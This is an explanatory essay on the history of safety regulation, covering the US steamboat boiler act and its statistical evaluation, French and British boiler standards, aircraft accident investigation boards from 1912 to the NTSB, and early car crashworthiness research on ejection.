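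These predictions assume that the earlier trend would have continued after 1852, which nobody can verify. The prediction for 1853 is higher than the actual rate in either 1851 or 1852, so it probably exaggerates the first year's effect. The expected rate then falls by about 12% a year, while the actual rate was almost the same in 1860 as in 1853. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to 42%, and at that pace the expected rate would have reached the actual one around 1864. On this reading, the improvement would have happened anyway, and the law brought it forward by about a decade. If the rate had instead leveled off at its 1846–1852 average, the reduction over the eight years would have been about 70%, and it might have lasted. The choice of trend therefore affects the estimate of the law's long-term value much more than the estimate of its early effect.

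Only three to ten boats exploded in each year after the act, so one bad month could change a year's rate considerably. Chance could explain one quiet year, but it is unlikely to explain eight in a row. Still, eight years are too few to establish a reliable new trend. The economists' separate model for 1852–1860 estimated four coefficients from nine observations, and it implied that crowding made explosions much rarer, the opposite of their main result.

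They used that model in a Chow test, which checks whether one set of coefficients fits two periods as well as separate sets do. The test compares the squared errors left over by the single model (7.94) with those left over by the two separate models (4.61 and 0.50). The paper subtracts 0.50 where it should add it, and reports a test statistic, F, of 5.31. The correct calculation is

$$F = \frac{[7.94 - (4.61 + 0.50)]/4}{(4.61 + 0.50)/28} \approx 3.9$$

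This is still above the critical value of 2.71, so the mistake does not affect the conclusion that something changed. The test also puts 1852 in the later period, although the act was not yet in force and 16 boats exploded that year.

The timing of the drop in explosions favors the law as its cause, though new technology could have caused it instead. Glass water gauges and separate feed pumps were spreading at about the same time, and builders were replacing cast iron with wrought iron in the ends of boilers. But owners bought such equipment gradually, and explosions fell from 16 to 5 in a single year. When Langlois and colleagues tested for a break in 1848 or 1850 instead, the effect was not significant. In 1854 and 1856 it was significant, though less strongly than at the real date. The law also made owners adopt some of this equipment sooner, so part of the technology's effect was due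 to the law.

The regression can't show which part of the law worked, because all of it took effect together. The pressure limit probably wasn't the part that worked, since Bernhardt found that crews often ignored it and inspectors were satisfied if they could hold pressures to 170 pounds per square inch. Mashaw gives most of the credit to the permanent inspectors, who could license crews and make rules, and who learned each year what worked.

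Comparing exempt boats with regulated ones might have given better evidence. The act exempted ferries, tugs and boats that carried no passengers. If these had kept exploding at the old rate while regulated boats improved, the case for the law would be much stronger. The comparison would still have been flawed, because some owners of exempt boats asked for inspections voluntarily.

### Whether research deserves the credit

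Langlois and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper that the federal government may have done more for safety by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating. They kept this claim in the abstract when they put the paper online in 1995. The archive's record lists no journal version, and Mashaw still described the paper as unpublished in 2008. He accepted its finding that the law had sped up an existing trend, but did not discuss the claim about research.

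The regression does not test that claim, because it has no variable for the Franklin Institute's experiments or for the Commissioner of Patents' report of 1849, which reprinted much of that work. Any gradual influence of research would be part of the time trend, along with better pumps, more experienced crews and thousands of small improvements by mechanics. The economists also suggest that ownership mattered, because an owner with fewer partners has more reason to supervise a crew. Between 1840 and 1860 the share of boats with five or more owners fell from 32% to 14%, and the trend would include any effect of that change too.

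The dates do not support the case for research either. The explosion rate fell by 80% between 1825 and 1829, before the experiments began, although it jumped again in 1830. The economists also found no significant break around 1850, when one should appear if the wide distribution of the 1849 report had made a large and immediate difference. Research may well have helped in ways that yearly totals cannot show, but the economists' data are much clearer evidence for the effect of the law.

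Some of the benefit of research may also have come through the law. Mashaw says that the institute's draft bill of 1836 contained all the technical provisions that Congress adopted in 1852. The bill would have required testing boilers at three times their working pressure. Congress chose one and a half times, and Mashaw could find no scientific reason for the change. If the tests caused much of the improvement, the institute had recommended an effective measure 16 years before Congress required it, even though the idea did not come from the institute's experiments.

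### French standards

France regulated boilers before it had any explosions of its own. In 1823 the interior minister heard about accidents in Britain and the United States and banned high-pressure engines near homes, which in practice banned them from cities. Industrialists objected, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. A commission that included Laplace and Ampère proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach and the fusible plates whose defect Bache later discovered. According to Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, early regulation was easier because France had only about 200 steam engines. Britain already had thousands of boilers, and a new standard would have meant either altering them or exempting them, which would have given their owners an unfair advantage.

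In 1828 a French official circular set the minimum thickness of a boiler by formula:

$$t = 0.018\,d\,(n-1) + 3$$

Here $t$ is the thickness in millimeters, $d$ the diameter in centimeters and $n$ the working pressure in atmospheres. Subtracting 1 accounts for atmospheric pressure on the outside. A typical Mississippi boiler, 42 inches across and working at 110 pounds per square inch, would have needed walls about 17 millimeters thick. American builders used a quarter of an inch, or about 6 millimeters.

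This large margin was meant to keep old, worn boilers safe, but French officials did much less to check for wear. Government mining engineers visited once a year and looked only at the outside. According to a complaint in a French engineering manual of 1830, compliance protected owners legally while poor maintenance caused most accidents. In 1865, under pressure from industry, the government abolished the thickness rule and the yearly visits. Fressoz estimates that about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in the 1860s in both France and Britain. Britain had no standards for factory boilers, so four decades of standards had not given France a clear advantage.

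### British inspection and inquiries

Britain regulated boilers on passenger steamships and trains, but left those in factories to their owners. Recorded explosions of factory boilers rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, when they killed 710 people. Until the 1880s the only official investigation was a coroner's inquest, which took place only if somebody had died. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes juries that knew little about boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. Coroners who wanted an engineer's help often could not find anyone to pay for it.

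In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association to inspect its members' boilers, partly to remove any pretext for government inspection. Insurance companies soon offered boiler insurance that included inspection. A parliamentary committee studied boiler explosions in 1870 and 1871 and rejected compulsory inspection, arguing that it would make owners feel less responsible for safety. Its chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee.

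Fressoz and Bartrip disagree about how well private inspection worked. Fressoz credits the insurers with lowering the British explosion rate from the 1870s. Their engineers visited five times a year, examined the inside of the boiler once, and tracked corrosion. About 2 in 10,000 inspected boilers exploded each year, a third of the national rate. Bartrip thinks private inspection never controlled explosions, because it was voluntary. In 1870 it covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, under a fifth of the total, and the owners who paid for it tended to be careful already. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down.

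The two views partly concern different years. Fressoz's figures indicate that insurers covered about half of British boilers by the 1880s, so they could have had more influence then than in 1870. But manufacturers had also begun to replace wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865, and they improved their riveting in the 1870s. Nobody has separated the effect of insurance from the effect of better manufacturing. The low explosion rate of insured boilers does not show that inspection prevented explosions, because careful owners would have had fewer explosions even without an inspector.

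The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade, a government department that could then order an inquiry. Factory boilers exploded 36 times in each of the two years before the act, and between 37 and 42 times a year from 1882 to 1885. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the act provided only for investigating explosions and did not require inspections or qualified attendants. Bartrip adds that the annual reports of these inquiries mostly described individual explosions and offered few general lessons.

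### Comparing countries

Fressoz gives these rates for 1882 to 1892:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The British rate is uncertain because nobody had counted the boilers. Bartrip's figures show about 39 explosions a year in the early 1880s. With the insurers' estimate of 120,000 boilers, the annual rate is closer to 3 than to 5 explosions per 10,000 boilers.

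Britain's explosion rate fell without compulsory inspection of factory boilers, so a law like the American one was not the only way to improve. France's early standards did not guarantee that its boilers were safer than Britain's. But these facts cannot show what would have happened if Britain had adopted the French formula in 1828, or if France had not. The two countries used boilers in different places and for different work, and French engines that threshed grain in the fields were more dangerous than those in factories.

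Many American boilers ran in remote sawmills, with poor machinery and little supervision, and the country had no safety standards for boilers on land. The high American explosion rate is therefore almost useless for judging the steamboat act of 1852, but it does suggest that decades of published research had not been enough to make land boilers safe.

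## Case investigations: aircraft accident boards

Yearly totals cannot show why a particular machine failed. British aviators began examining crashed aircraft methodically in 1912, when the country had only a few hundred licensed pilots and no system of civil aviation rules.

On May 13 of that year, Edward Fisher took off from Brooklands in a Flanders monoplane with an American passenger, Victor Mason. The aircraft stalled in a turn at 100 or 200 feet, meaning its wings lost most of their lift. It dived into the ground and caught fire, and both men died. Amusing Planet's *The First Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2022) explains that the crash was puzzling because the weather was good, Fisher was a capable pilot, and nothing on the aircraft seemed to have broken. The Royal Aero Club, which issued pilots' certificates, had recently set up a Public Safety and Accidents Investigation Committee.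 Its members consulted the makers of the aircraft and the engine, according to Aviation Safety Network, an online database of crashes. The committee blamed Fisher for how he flew the turn, and added that he might have kept control if he had worn a seat strap.

The club was a private body. The government took up the work in 1915, when it appointed Captain George Cockburn, who had investigated accidents for the club, to investigate crashes in the Royal Flying Corps. Britain's present accident board, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), traces its origins to his appointment. General rules for civil flying followed in 1919.

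### From the wreckage to a recommendation

Investigators try to reach the wreckage before anyone moves it, because the position of the pieces is evidence. A wing lying half a mile behind the rest of an aircraft, for example, probably came off in the air, but investigators cannot tell this from its position once it has been moved. Edward Petre died in a crash at Marske, on the Yorkshire coast, on Christmas Eve 1912. Police moved the aircraft to a stable before the club's representative arrived, and he could learn very little from it there, according to a contemporary report reprinted by Aviation Safety Network.

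Investigators then put the events in order, using the wreckage, witness statements, weather records, radio messages and, in modern aircraft, data recorders. The order matters because a crash breaks many parts that were working a second earlier. A propeller with a missing blade may have caused the crash or may have lost the blade when it hit the ground. The broken metal can help investigators tell which, because metal that cracked slowly over months usually looks different from metal that broke in one blow.

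The investigators then test competing explanations. On August 31, 1940, an airliner crashed near Lovettsville, Virginia, killing all 25 people aboard. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated American crashes at the time, included separate sections in its report on mechanical failure, structural failure, disability of the crew, fire, turbulence, heavy rain, sabotage and lightning. For each one, the investigators could ask what traces it would have left and look for them. They concluded that a lightning flash close to the aircraft had disabled the pilots. A flash that stuns two people may leave no mark on the wreck, so they reached this conclusion partly by elimination, which is weaker than direct evidence.

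An accident board states its conclusion as a probable cause, often with a list of contributory causes. Calling the cause "probable" lets the board publish its best explanation without the certainty that a criminal court would demand. The board doesn't assign legal blame, and *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) recommends the same practice for investigating AI failures. The board also recommends changes to whoever can make them, such as an airline, a manufacturer or a regulator. A recommendation can be good even when the cause is uncertain. For example, seat straps would have been worth having even if the committee was wrong about Fisher's turn.

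### Adding cases together

Learning which causes are common requires combining many investigations, but in the 1920s the US Army, Navy and Commerce Department each classified accidents differently. In February 1928 they asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, for a standard method of classifying them. A special committee met 16 times and produced NACA's *Aircraft Accidents* (1928).

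Under its method, an analyst classified each accident by what happened (such as a collision in flight or a forced landing) and by how badly each person was hurt and the aircraft was damaged. The analyst then assigned a percentage of the accident to each immediate cause and recorded underlying causes, such as inexperience or faulty inspection.

In the committee's worked example, a seaplane's engine stopped at 200 feet, over land between a bay and the open sea. The pilot started to land in the sea, changed his mind at 100 feet, turned toward the bay, stalled and spun into the ground. The passenger died. A gear tooth in the ignition system had broken at a crack that a factory inspector could have seen. The committee attributed 40% of the accident to the pilot's poor technique, 35% to his error of judgment, and 25% to the ignition system.

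With every accident divided up in this way, the share of all accidents due to a cause is an average. If $w_{ik}$ is the fraction of accident $i$ charged to cause $k$, and there are $N$ accidents, then

$$S_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{ik}$$

so the seaplane adds 0.25 of an accident to the total for ignition systems. The sum means something only if every organization uses the same categories. If the Army counts a stall after engine failure as an engine accident and the Navy counts it as a pilot's error, their combined figures describe neither.

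The committee also learned more by sorting the same accidents in several ways than it could from a list of causes. Pilots' errors accounted for more than half of all accidents, which gave designers little to work on. But sorting accidents by type and by result showed that tail spins, in which a stalled aircraft drops while rotating, were by far the most common kind of fatal accident. Designers could make aircraft less likely to spin, and instructors could teach pilots to recover.

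The percentages were less reliable than they looked. Critics said that different analysts would weight the same accident differently. According to Holloway and Johnson's *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days*, the committee replied in 1930 that its members had each independently analyzed the same six reports, and that their results differed remarkably little from the average. This is modest evidence, since the members had spent months agreeing on the definitions. Analysts can also agree on a number that has no clear meaning. The seaplane would have flown on without the broken gear tooth, and it would probably have landed safely without the late turn. Each was therefore necessary for the crash, and a split of 75 to 25 is closer to a judgment about blame. Accident boards have since given up such percentages, though courts still use them to divide liability.

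By 1930 the three services had applied the method to 2,832 accidents, 1,400 of them civil, and had attributed slightly under half to pilots. Even this figure depended on how the committee classified mistakes. The committee acknowledged that every defect in an aircraft results from someone's mistake, and that its decision to count only mistakes by the people operating the aircraft as human error was more or less arbitrary. It classified a designer's mistake as an equipment failure.

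The 1928 method also had a class for equipment failures that caused no accident, such as an engine failure followed by a safe landing. These near misses could have given early warning of accidents, but the committee dropped the class in 1936.

### One department with two jobs

The Air Commerce Act of 1926, which the aviation industry had asked Congress to pass, made the Commerce Department responsible for both regulating and promoting air travel. The department licensed pilots, certified aircraft, ran the navigation lights and radio beacons, and made and enforced safety rules. Section 2(e) of the act also required it to investigate accidents and make their causes public.

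The department's Aeronautics Branch published detailed reports at first, but after pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested, it switched to half-yearly statistics with percentages for each cause. Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, follows the resulting dispute through newspapers and the Congressional Record. After an airliner crashed near Mount Taylor, New Mexico, in September 1929, Senator Sam Bratton of that state asked for the findings, but the department would give them to him only in confidence.

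Officials had a reasonable case for secrecy. They had no power to compel witnesses, and people spoke more freely in private. Senator Hiram Bingham described a fatal crash that investigators could not explain until a friend of the dead pilot confided that the two had been drinking before the flight. Officials also feared lawsuits, and thought investigators who had to defend their findings in public would write "unknown" more often. Secret investigations could still lead to safety measures. Clarence Young, who headed the branch, said the New Mexico crash had led to a change of route, and another crash had led to a rule requiring pilots of passenger planes to land if the weather forced them below 500 feet.

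The secrecy was selective, however. The Commerce Secretary admitted to senators that the department had told some airlines the causes of their accidents, while the families of the dead got no such information. In January 1930 a Central Air Lines aircraft crashed and burned near an airfield, and the company's employees destroyed the wreck almost at once. A Commerce Department supervisor had given them permission, explaining that wreckage lying around had a bad effect when "we are trying to sell aviation to the public".

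The Interstate Commerce Commission already published its findings on train accidents, and the law barred the use of those findings in civil suits. Bingham proposed the same arrangement for aircraft accidents, along with the power to summon witnesses, but the Senate dropped his bill in June 1930.

### The Rockne crash

On March 31, 1931, a Fokker F-10 of Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) left Kansas City for Wichita with six passengers and two pilots. About an hour and a half later, people near Bazaar, Kansas, heard its engines above low cloud. The plane came out of the cloud tilted and diving, and a witness saw part of a wing float down after it. Everyone aboard died, including Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach and one of the most famous men in American sport.

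The crash site was unguarded for hours, and souvenir hunters picked it over. Newspapers around the country demanded an explanation, and on April 3 the Aeronautics Branch broke with its policy by offering one. Investigators had dug up the right engine but could not find its propeller. They supposed that ice had come off the hub and smashed a blade, and that the unbalanced propeller had then shaken itself loose and shaken the wing off.

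Five days later the branch withdrew this account, after the propeller had turned up in the ground beneath where the engine had been. The new theory was that ice had disabled the pilot's instruments, and that he had lost his bearings in cloud, gone into a dive, and torn the wing off by pulling out too sharply. The aviation columnist Ernie Pyle, who had believed the first explanation, admitted in print that he had been wrong. The investigators had treated an incomplete search as evidence that the propeller was missing, and because they published early, everyone could see the mistake.

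The investigators then examined the wing, which was made of glued layers of wood, so an inspector could not see the joints without opening it up. The Rockne Society's *90 Years Later* reports that they found failed joints and separating layers in the main spar, the beam that carries the load along the wing. Moisture may have weakened the glue. Another possible cause was flutter, in which a wing or control surface vibrates in the airflow and the vibration grows until something breaks.

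The government barred F-10s from carrying passengers until they passed a thorough inspection. It also required counterweights, a remedy for flutter, on the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft). By late June, 20 of the 36 grounded aircraft were flying again, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Fokker F10A in Bazaar*. Few American customers wanted a wooden-winged Fokker after that.

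Historians still disagree about whether the branch ever officially stated a cause. The New York Times treated the April 8 announcement as the official finding, and Johnson does too. Aviation Safety Network says the government never published a probable cause. That view seems fair for the weakness in the wing, which the government acted on, because the April 3 announcement warned that it was not an official finding. The inspections dealt with rotten glue and the counterweights with flutter, so officials could address both dangers without deciding which had killed Rockne.

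Johnson calls the crash the focusing event that ended the secrecy. It provided the final push, but Young had told an aviation convention the previous August that the department's position was "rapidly becoming untenable". Three years later, in June 1934, Congress adopted the arrangement that the railroads already had. The law let the department summon witnesses and hold public hearings, required a statement of probable cause after any death or serious injury, and kept the findings out of civil suits.

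### The Cutting crash

At about 3:30 in the morning on May 6, 1935, another TWA airliner, a Douglas DC-2 flying from Los Angeles to Newark, crashed near Atlanta, Missouri. Fog had been too thick for it to make its scheduled stop at Kansas City, and the pilots were short of fuel and flying very low, trying to reach an emergency field. Five of the 13 people aboard died, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico.

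This time the investigation was public. The *Report of the Accident Board* (1935), from the Bureau of Air Commerce (the renamed Aeronautics Branch), records that two Commerce Department officials heard 59 witnesses in six days and took 907 pages of testimony. The officials gave the probable cause as an unintentional collision with the ground while flying low in fog and darkness. Among the contributory causes, they listed a Weather Bureau forecast that had missed the fog. They also listed the decision by TWA's staff in Albuquerque to let the aircraft leave although they knew its radio did not work on one of the night frequencies, and most of the blame fell on the airline.

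The airline blamed the government, because the bureau ran the radio beams that pilots followed to find an airport in cloud. TWA's president, Jack Frye, told a Senate committee in 1936 that the Kansas City beam had been off while the aircraft was trying to find its way through the fog above the city. Other witnesses were nearly as hostile. Jay Mount, who had been in charge of maintaining the airways, testified that he had found the same lights meaning "danger" at one field and "safety" at another. He said that the bureau had dismissed him for telling the committee. When he added that his superior, Rex Martin, had threatened his reputation, Martin jumped up and shouted that it was a lie, according to Time's *Transport Safety Search*.

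A Senate investigator also complained that the bureau blamed more than 80% of crashes on weather or pilots. It was impossible to tell from the figure alone whether it was correct or officials were avoiding blame for their own mistakes. In June 1936 the committee, under Senator Royal Copeland, concluded that faulty navigation aids had caused the crash.

Copeland's committee was not neutral either. Its members had lost a colleague, and Frye had a strong reason to blame the beam, since the bureau had blamed his company. The committee did clear one government employee, the keeper of the airway station at Kirksville, near the crash. But it's now hard to tell how much the beam contributed, because everyone who investigated the question had a stake in the answer. Even if the bureau's two officials were honest and right about every detail, they worked for the organization that ran the beam, and neither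 the Senate nor the airline had to believe them.

### Separating the investigator from the regulator

Congress decided that the bureau was reluctant to admit its own part in accidents and too close to the airlines to be objective, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Accident Investigation* explains. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 set up a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents and recommend changes, free of pressure from industry or government, but the board lasted less than two years.

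President Franklin Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board in a reorganization that took effect on June 30, 1940. Critics accused him of not caring about lives, and they could point to more than a year without a fatal airline crash. Roosevelt answered that civil aviation had three independent agencies, none with a voice in the Cabinet. Two months later, a crash at Lovettsville killed Senator Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota, but it is poor evidence for either side because lightning caused it.

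The division of work changed several times:

| Period | Investigated accidents | Made safety rules | Ran the airways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–1938 | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| 1938–1940 | Air Safety Board | Civil Aeronautics Authority | Administrator of Civil Aeronautics |
| 1940–1958 | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Board | Civil Aeronautics Administration |
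| 1958–1967 | Civil Aeronautics Board | Federal Aviation Agency | Federal Aviation Agency |
| Since 1967 | National Transportation Safety Board | Federal Aviation Administration | Federal Aviation Administration |

After 1940 the investigators could criticize the people who ran the beacons, which would have helped in the Cutting case, but the board they worked for also wrote the safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), by contrast, has never been a regulator, but it began inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1974 Congress declared that an agency could investigate properly only if it was completely separate from every other agency, and the board left the department in 1975.

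The case for separating investigators from regulators is that a regulator's own rules and equipment may have helped cause an accident, and the public has little reason to trust a regulator that clears itself. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. A year later, the board concluded that air traffic control, which the FAA runs, had contributed to the collision, and sent the FAA 33 recommendations, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026) reported that the board's members also discussed warnings the FAA had ignored. FAA staff could have written the same report about their own agency, but doing so would have taken unusual courage.

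Separating the board from the regulator also has drawbacks. A regulator knows its industry and can act on a finding the same day, while a board has to persuade someone else to act. The NTSB, with about 400 people, also can't employ an expert on every engine and cockpit, so it admits outside organizations to its investigations as parties. For the Potomac collision these included the airline, the Army, the manufacturers, the pilots' and controllers' unions and the FAA. The parties know the equipment best, but most of them could lose a great deal from the result. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports criticism of the board's dependence on them. The board limits the risk of bias by writing the analysis and the probable cause itself, but it still relies on manufacturers to explain their own machines.

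### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, was the first jet airliner. It flew so high that its cabin pressure had to be kept about 8 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside. Each flight pressurized and then depressurized the cabin.

On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up over the sea near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets. A committee of engineers thought an engine fire was the most likely cause and ordered about 50 modifications. Flights resumed on March 23. On April 8, a second Comet broke up south of Naples, killing 21 people.

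The government now gave the problem to its aviation laboratory, the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough. Naval ships were already recovering the Elba wreck from the seabed, and the engineers fitted the pieces onto a frame. They also considered metal fatigue, in which a part cracks after repeated loads, none large enough to break it alone.

To test for fatigue, the engineers put the cabin of a previously flown Comet in a large tank and filled both with water. They pumped more water into the cabin until its pressure matched that in flight, then let the pressure fall, while hydraulic jacks bent the wings as the air would. Each cycle took minutes and simulated a whole flight. As in the hydrostatic test of a boiler, the water prevented an explosion, which would have destroyed the evidence.

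The aircraft had made 1,230 pressurized flights before the test. After about 1,830 more cycles in the tank, the cabin split, starting at the corner of a window. The engineers measured the stress near the window corners at about 70% of what the metal could bear, well above what the designers had expected.

The experiment showed that a Comet's cabin could fail from fatigue within a few years of normal flying, but not that the Elba aircraft had failed that way. That aircraft had made only 1,290 flights when it broke up, and the one lost near Naples about 900, while the cabin tested in the tank lasted some 3,060. Fatigue lives vary a great deal even between identical parts, so the gap did not rule out fatigue. A piece of cabin roof recovered from the Elba wreck had signs of fatigue at the corner of an opening for a radio aerial. Marks on the wing showed that pieces of the cabin had struck it,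 so the cabin had burst while the wing was still in place. Lord Cohen's court of inquiry, which reported in 1955, attributed the Elba crash to fatigue. It thought the same explanation probably applied to the Naples aircraft, which lay in water too deep for salvage.

De Havilland had also tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it survived about 16,000 cycles, which seemed more than enough. But the engineers had earlier used the same section for a strength test, at up to twice the working pressure. That overload slightly stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those corners, which made it harder for cracks to open later. Aircraft in service had never been overloaded this way, so the test section lasted far longer than they did.

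De Havilland's Comet exceeded the British rules, which had required a cabin to withstand one large load. After the inquiry, regulators wanted evidence that a cabin would survive repeated loads over its working life, and it became normal to test a complete airframe through thousands of simulated flights. In 1956 the United States gave designers the alternative of fail-safe design, in which the structure must still carry its load after one main part has broken, so safety does not depend on predicting correctly when the first crack will appear.

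### Few cases, hindsight and refusals

The Comet investigators had an intact aircraft of the same type to test until it broke, and a wreck in water shallow enough to reach. Most boards have less evidence and sometimes have to generalize from one or two crashes. In September 1912, two British military monoplanes crashed within a week, killing four officers. Aviation Safety Network traces the second crash to a bracing wire that came loose. In response, the army banned all monoplanes for five months, although biplanes had bracing wires too. A government committee later concluded that having a single pair of wings had not caused the accidents.

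As flying becomes safer, boards have fewer crashes to learn from. In 1975 the FAA and NASA set up a system for pilots and others to report near misses voluntarily, with some protection from punishment. By 2001 it had collected more than 300,000 reports. The reports give investigators far more cases to study, but they can't be used to calculate accident rates because nobody knows how many events go unreported.

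Investigators also judge decisions already knowing the outcome. In the NACA's example, the committee observed that the seaplane pilot had had two chances to land safely and had taken neither. He had perhaps 20 seconds, with a dead engine, to choose between them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who do not. The decision to let Cutting's aircraft leave Albuquerque with a faulty radio looks reckless for the same reason. Judging how dangerous it was would require knowing how many flights left with a similar fault and landed normally, which no investigation of a single crash can establish.

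A regulator may reject a board's recommendations even when the board is right. On June 12, 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario. The loss of pressure collapsed part of the cabin floor and damaged the controls that ran beneath it, but the pilots landed the plane and nobody died. The NTSB found that baggage handlers could close the door without properly locking it. It recommended that the FAA require a better lock, and vents in the floor to equalize the pressure. The FAA's head instead accepted the manufacturer's promise to fix the lock through service bulletins, which did not legally bind the airlines.

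On March 3, 1974, the same door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. Washington Monthly called it a classic case of "blood-on-the-runway" regulation. A binding order might not have saved them, since the factory's records wrongly showed that workers had already modified the lock on that aircraft. The vents the board had asked for might well have kept the floor and controls intact even after the door came off.

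## Injury records and crash tests: research on car safety

Accident boards mostly ask why a machine crashed. In the 1930s Hugh DeHaven, an American inventor, began asking what injured the people inside and why some of them survived. If the vehicle's structure was part of the answer, designers could save lives even in crashes that nobody prevented. Engineers now use the term "crashworthiness" for how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash.

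In 1917, while DeHaven was training as a military pilot, his aircraft collided with another and he was the only survivor, according to Ramsey's *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)* (2015). Other pilots attributed his survival to luck, but he suspected that the structure of the cockpit had contributed to it. He returned to the subject in 1935, after seeing a car crash that badly injured the driver's face, and started collecting newspaper reports of people who had survived long falls.

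In 1942 he published an analysis of eight of these falls, from heights of 50 to 150 feet. An extract from Guru Madhavan's book *Applied Minds*, published on Scroll.in, describes a 27-year-old woman who fell from a seventh-floor window and hit a roof of pine boards with her head at 40 miles per hour. She survived with a cut scalp and a fractured vertebra in her neck. The boards broke under her, slowing her over a longer distance than solid ground would have.

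DeHaven concluded that the human body could briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity (200 g) if the force acted across the body and not along its length. Vehicle builders could therefore save lives by softening impacts and spreading the pressure. His evidence was thin because he had studied only eight people, all survivors, so it could show that people sometimes live through such forces but not how often.

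### Stopping distance

The physics behind DeHaven's conclusion is simple. If something moving at speed $v$ comes to rest over a distance $d$, its average deceleration is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

so doubling the stopping distance halves the average force. DeHaven once said that hitting a surface at 50 miles per hour could put less force on the head than slipping on ice, if the surface dented by five or six inches. Fifty miles per hour is 22.4 meters per second, and six inches is 0.152 meters, which gives

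$$a = \frac{22.4^2}{2 \times 0.152} \approx 1{,}650 \text{ m/s}^2$$

or about 170 g. Suppose that a head hits ice at 15 miles per hour and stops within a quarter of an inch, the little that skin and bone can give. The same formula gives about 360 g. These are averages, and the peak force is higher. It also matters how large an area takes the force, since a narrow steering wheel hub can break ribs that a broad padded panel would leave intact.

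DeHaven compared a car to a packing case. A good case doesn't burst open or let its contents knock about inside. When a car hits a wall at 30 miles per hour and its front crumples by two feet, the passenger compartment slows at an average of about 15 g. Passengers in seat belts slow down with it, but those without belts keep moving at nearly 30 miles per hour until they hit the dashboard, which stops them within only an inch or two.

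### Cornell's crash records

DeHaven's paper led Cornell University Medical College to set up a crash injury project in 1942, which he directed. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history commissioned by the US Department of Transportation, describes how the project expanded from aircraft to cars. In 1949, Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police began asking officers to record in detail how people died in car crashes. In 1951, the insurer Liberty Mutual and the seat belt manufacturer Hickok asked Cornell to study car injuries. The Automotive Crash Injury Research project started collecting cases in parts of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina in 1953.

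Much of the money came from the Army's Surgeon General, through a military commission on accidental injuries. The armed forces had a practical reason to pay, since the Air Force had found that car crashes put more of its people in hospital than anything else. The National Institutes of Health, Ford and Chrysler also contributed. Cornell later prepared a set of injury tables, *Automotive crash injury research*, for the Public Health Service and the carmakers' trade association.

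In each participating district, police filled in a special form and took photographs whenever a crash injured someone in a car. The doctors who examined the injured added medical details. By May 1956 the project had usable reports from 14 states and the city of Minneapolis, covering 3,261 cars and 7,337 people.

In *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities* (1958), Tourin used the Cornell reports to test the belief, common at the time, that it was safer to be "thrown clear" of a crash than to stay in the car. Of the 997 occupants who were thrown out through a door that had burst open, 121 (12.1%) died, compared with 147 (2.5%) of the 5,990 who stayed inside.

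The fivefold difference overstates the danger of ejection, because doors burst open more often in violent crashes, which kill more people anyway. Tourin therefore compared people in the same seat and in crashes of similar severity, which the project graded by the damage to the car. In moderately severe crashes, for example, 6 of the 578 right front-seat passengers who stayed inside died. At that rate, 1.2 of the 115 people ejected from the same seat would have died, but 14 did. Across all seats and grades, Tourin estimated that 53 of the ejected occupants would have died if they had stayed inside, 68 fewer than the 121 who did die. Preventing ejection would thus have avoided about a quarter of the 268 deaths in the sample.

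One entry in Tourin's table is too low, apparently because he multiplied by the 6 deaths in a group instead of its 18 people. Correcting it raises the expected deaths to 58 and lowers the avoidable share to just under 24%, which barely changes the conclusion. Tourin's adjustment has a much larger effect, since it implies that ejection roughly doubled the risk of death and that most of the fivefold difference came from worse crashes and more dangerous seats.

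Tourin estimated that preventing ejection would save about 5,500 lives a year in the United States. He applied the 25% reduction to deaths on rural roads and 10% to deaths in cities, where crashes were usually milder. The 10% was a guess, but it accounted for only about 300 of the 5,500 lives. Huelke and Gikas (1966) later reached a similar result in *Ejection* after visiting the scenes of 139 fatal crashes. They attributed 48 of the 177 deaths to ejection and judged that seat belts would have prevented 80% of those, or about 22% of all the deaths.

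### Door latches and seat belts

American carmakers fitted stronger door latches to their 1956 models. The old latches resisted only vertical and sideways forces. The new ones had a metal lip that also kept the two halves from sliding apart lengthwise when a crash twisted the frame.

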